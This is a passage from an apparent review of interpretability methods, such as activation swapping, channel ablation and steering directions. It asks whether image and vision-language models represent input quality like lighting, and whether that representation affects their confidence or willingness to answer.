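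Elazar and colleagues check for such damage by removing the same number of random directions, and by giving the model the removed labels back and retraining its output layer. In one test, on grammatical relations between words, they removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions. Accuracy fell to 7%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it, to 12%. Returning the labels restored accuracy only to 74%, so the procedure had destroyed more than the grammatical information.

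**Incomplete removal** is the opposite problem. The method removes only what a linear probe can read. If dim light also made the embeddings scatter more widely around the points in the table, some of that extra scatter would remain after the removal, and the later, nonlinear layers could still respond to it.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, used separately trained probes to measure whether interventions on BERT changed the target property completely and left other properties alone. They found a trade-off between the two. Methods that removed a property were far less reliable than methods that replaced its value with another, such as singular with plural. For lighting, this suggests making the embedding of a dusk image resemble that of a noon image rather than erasing the lighting information.

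### Swapping activations between two images

One way to replace a value is to copy it from another image:

1. Run the model on the noon photograph and save the activity of one component, such as a layer.
2. Run the model on the dusk photograph, but replace that component's activity with the saved activity.
3. Let the later layers run, and check whether the output moves towards the one for the noon photograph.

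A full swap transfers everything that differs between the photographs. To transfer only the light, researchers can swap along a single direction v of length 1:

h_new = h_dusk + (v · h_noon − v · h_dusk) v

In the table above, transferring the noon bowl's light to the dusk mug adds 2 to both of the mug's numbers. This gives (5, 1), which is the mug's embedding at noon and contains no information about the bowl itself.

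*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how such a swap can work through a pathway the model does not normally use. Suppose a component has two numbers. The first is 4 at noon and 0 at dusk, but no later layer uses it. The second strongly affects confidence but is 0 in both photographs. The light therefore does not normally affect confidence through this component.

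If researchers copy only the noon value along the diagonal between the two numbers into the dusk activity, the dusk activity changes from (0, 0) to (2, 2). Confidence changes because the second number is no longer 0, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that the model uses this direction to adjust to the light. Swapping the whole component would reveal the mistake, because the activity would become (4, 0), with the second number still at 0, and confidence would not change. Makelov and colleagues found misleading directions of this kind in real language models.

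An intervention that shows no effect can also be misleading. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test that measured an effect of exactly zero because the code had pushed a feature in the wrong direction and the output layer had clipped the result. A null result is convincing only if the same procedure can detect a known effect.

### Illusions in denoising models

In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, Ranka and Chopra (2026) used zeroing and swapping to study brightness and colour illusions. Each of their 35 images had two regions that have the same physical colour but look different to people because of their surroundings. Each image also had a matched control that showed the objects on a plain white background, without the context that causes the illusion.

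The paper describes a study of nine models (six denoising models and three image classifiers), but its tables include a fourth classifier. The researchers added noise to each image, ran it through the frozen model once, and compared the activity in the two regions. They reported the result as Cohen's d, the average difference across images divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

In the main model, which was trained on photographs of churches, d reached 0.66 in an attention layer at the narrowest part of the network. The difference in activity was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for the illusions as for the controls. The highest d in any layer ranged from 0.57 to 0.98 across the denoising models and from 0.21 to 0.49 across the classifiers.

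To test whether this signal affects later processing, Ranka and Chopra selected 140 of the 512 channels in the layer just before the attention layer. These were the channels with a d of at least 0.5 in either direction. Setting them to zero reduced the illusion signal in the attention layer by 43.8%. Setting 140 randomly chosen channels to zero reduced it by an average of 4.7% across 500 random sets.

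The 43.8% is too high because they chose the channels and tested them on the same 35 images. When they chose the channels on 34 images and tested them on the one left out, the median reduction was 21.8%, and the signal fell in 32 of the 35 cases. When they left out a fifth of the images at a time, the median was 8.7%. Both medians are within the range that covers 95% of the random sets (−21.4% to 28.2%). The evidence that these channels matter more than others is therefore weaker than the main comparison suggests.

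Ranka and Chopra then tried to transfer the illusion into a control image. They replaced a layer's activity for the control image with that for the matching illusion image, and measured how far the brightness difference between the two regions moved towards its value in the illusion image. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete transfer), the main model scored about 0.004 in a single denoising step. Three other denoising models scored between −0.0004 and 0.005. None of these results was distinguishable from zero.

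They call such representations "perceptual phantoms", which they define as "active in internal processing yet invisible to any output-based evaluation". If a model represented image quality in the same way, it could encode the loss of signal at dusk without this affecting its output.

### Whether the phantoms are real

One of the study's controls undermines the transfer result. Ranka and Chopra used the same single-step procedure to inject an artificial brightness offset of two standard deviations, and this did not measurably change the pixels either. They conclude that the procedure transmits no injected difference to the pixels. Its failure to transmit the illusion is therefore not evidence that the illusion signal is special. Their 20-step version also gave a null result, but they report no successful transfer that would show this version can detect an effect.

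The channels have some effect on the output. At the two main noise levels, zeroing the 140 channels in the layer used for the 43.8% result changed the restored image, measured by squared error, 18 to 21% more than zeroing random channels did. In the attention layer, zeroing the illusion-sensitive channels changed it 9 to 14% less than zeroing random channels did. All of these changes were tiny, but they are inconsistent with a signal that is invisible in the output.

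A denoising model's output pixels are also a poor test of whether it is subject to an illusion. The model learns to restore the true pixels, and the two regions have the same physical colour, so it should give them the same colour even if it uses the surroundings to interpret each one.

The signal also may not represent an illusion. Units deep in a network respond to large areas of an image, so activity at one region may just reflect its surroundings. The white-background controls cannot rule this out, because they remove the surroundings along with the illusion. When Ranka and Chopra rotated the rest of the picture but kept each region's immediate background, the difference in activity hardly changed, which is compatible with units responding to that background.

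The advantage of denoising models is also uncertain. On images without added noise, the highest d was 0.47 for the church denoising model and 0.44 for the classifier ResNet-50. One untrained copy of another denoising model scored 0.74, slightly above the trained version's 0.71.

The study has a more basic limit as evidence about input quality. The illusions change a region's surroundings, not the light on a scene, and both regions are equally clear. The study also examined only pixel output, so it did not test whether the model adjusts its confidence.

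### Filters that remove blur, noise and darkness

Studies of image restoration address input quality more directly. In *Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution* (2021), Xie, Wang and colleagues examined networks that enlarge images while removing blur and noise. They compared each network with a baseline version that could only enlarge images, and estimated how much each filter (a small grid of weights) contributed to removing blur or noise. They then reset the top 1% of filters to their baseline values.

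Resetting the blur filters stopped a network from removing blur but left its ability to remove noise largely intact, and resetting the noise filters had the reverse effect. For blurry images, resetting the chosen filters changed the output about 100 times as much as resetting random ones.

Xie and colleagues also used the filters to identify the type of damage in new images, with 98% accuracy for noise and 96% for blur. But they define a filter's contribution by comparing the network's output with the clean original. A network in ordinary use has no clean original, so this accuracy does not show that the network itself computes the type of damage.

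Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring without Forgetting*, applied a similar method to a network that brightens low-light photographs. The table gives the network's output quality on 100 test images, measured as peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. The unprocessed dark photographs scored 9.72.

| Share of filters reset | Filters chosen for low light | Random filters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.23 | 20.23 |
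| 0.5% | 17.13 | 21.83 |
| 1% | 13.16 | 18.01 |
| All chosen filters (2 to 3%) | 8.72 | 15.47 |

Resetting the chosen 1% of filters made the squared error about five times as large, compared with 1.7 times for random filters. The model's handling of darkness therefore seems to depend on a small set of filters, as its handling of blur and noise does. Small differences in the table mean little, though, since resetting a random 0.5% of the filters improved the output by 1.6 decibels.

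Feng and colleagues changed the network's weights, not its internal representation of how dark a particular photograph was. Their experiment shows which filters the network needs to brighten an image, but a network could brighten every image without representing how dark any of them is.

Their full system does select its filters according to the condition of the image. A separate classifier uses the features of a frozen encoder to predict whether the photograph needs brightening or the removal of rain, haze or snow. It correctly identified every low-light photograph in the test, but each condition came from a different dataset, so the classifier may have relied on other differences between the datasets. The researchers also built this selection step themselves, so it does not show that ordinary training produces one.

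### Steering image encoders and models' caution

In general image encoders, researchers have mostly changed features related to content. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders, which express a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In that study, 10 to 15% of neurons and features could steer CLIP's output. Suppressing selected features made CLIP less vulnerable to one kind of disturbance, misleading text in images.

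*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) added or subtracted the directions that linear probes had learned for visual concepts. The models' descriptions of the images often changed to match the concept added or removed. This suggests that a decoded direction can influence an answer, but not that it can make a model more cautious.

*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* found that the models' caution depended on the output measured. In the thickest fog, with a visibility of 1.95 metres, four of the five models did no better than guessing among four options. Their average confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the options, was still 68 to 84%. However, how often the models chose "too unclear" did track their accuracy. Researchers who intervene on image quality should therefore measure both confidence and willingness to answer.

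The closest evidence of adjustment comes from *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026), which contains 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos and questions. One version of each pair contains enough information to answer the question. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early, or the question has no answer.

Linear probes distinguished the two versions even when the researchers trained them on one set of videos and tested them on another. The best probe ranked a random unanswerable case above a random answerable one 91% of the time. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test labels to choose the best layer.

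The models often answered even when the evidence was insufficient. On the videos with hidden outcomes, one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer 21.9% of the time, but 88.9% of the time when told to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. Pramono and colleagues also found that pushing a model's activity along a "void" direction at a single layer could make it decline or stop it from declining. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction learned from hidden outcomes also worked on other kinds of question, but the direction learned from videos that ended too early did not.

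The intervention changes the model's caution as well as the content of its answer. But a direction that simply triggers refusals would produce the same result, even if it normally carried no information about missing evidence.

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Dr. No*. They selected features that were more active when a vision-language model correctly chose "Unanswerable" than when it correctly answered a question, so the features may represent the decision to decline instead of the reason for it. Strengthening these features and weakening those linked to answering gave a better balance between answering and declining than rejecting low-confidence answers did. The benefit was largest when the image and question did not match, and smaller when the correct answer was missing from the options. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single signal controls declining,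 so declining because of poor light may depend on a different signal.

None of these studies changed what a model encodes about the lighting and then measured its confidence or caution. Ge and colleagues' robot hand comes close, because it relies more on touch when a score for the effect of the light is low. But its designers themselves trained that score and connected it to the hand's movements.

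Researchers could test an ordinary model by photographing the same scenes in bright and dim light and finding a direction in its activations that tracks the loss of signal. They could then take the value along that direction from a dim photograph and insert it when the model processes the bright one. If the model used this information to adjust for lost signal, it would give the same answer with less confidence, or decline to answer more often. Transferring the value from a bright photograph to a dim one should have the opposite effect, and transferring values along random directions should have neither effect.
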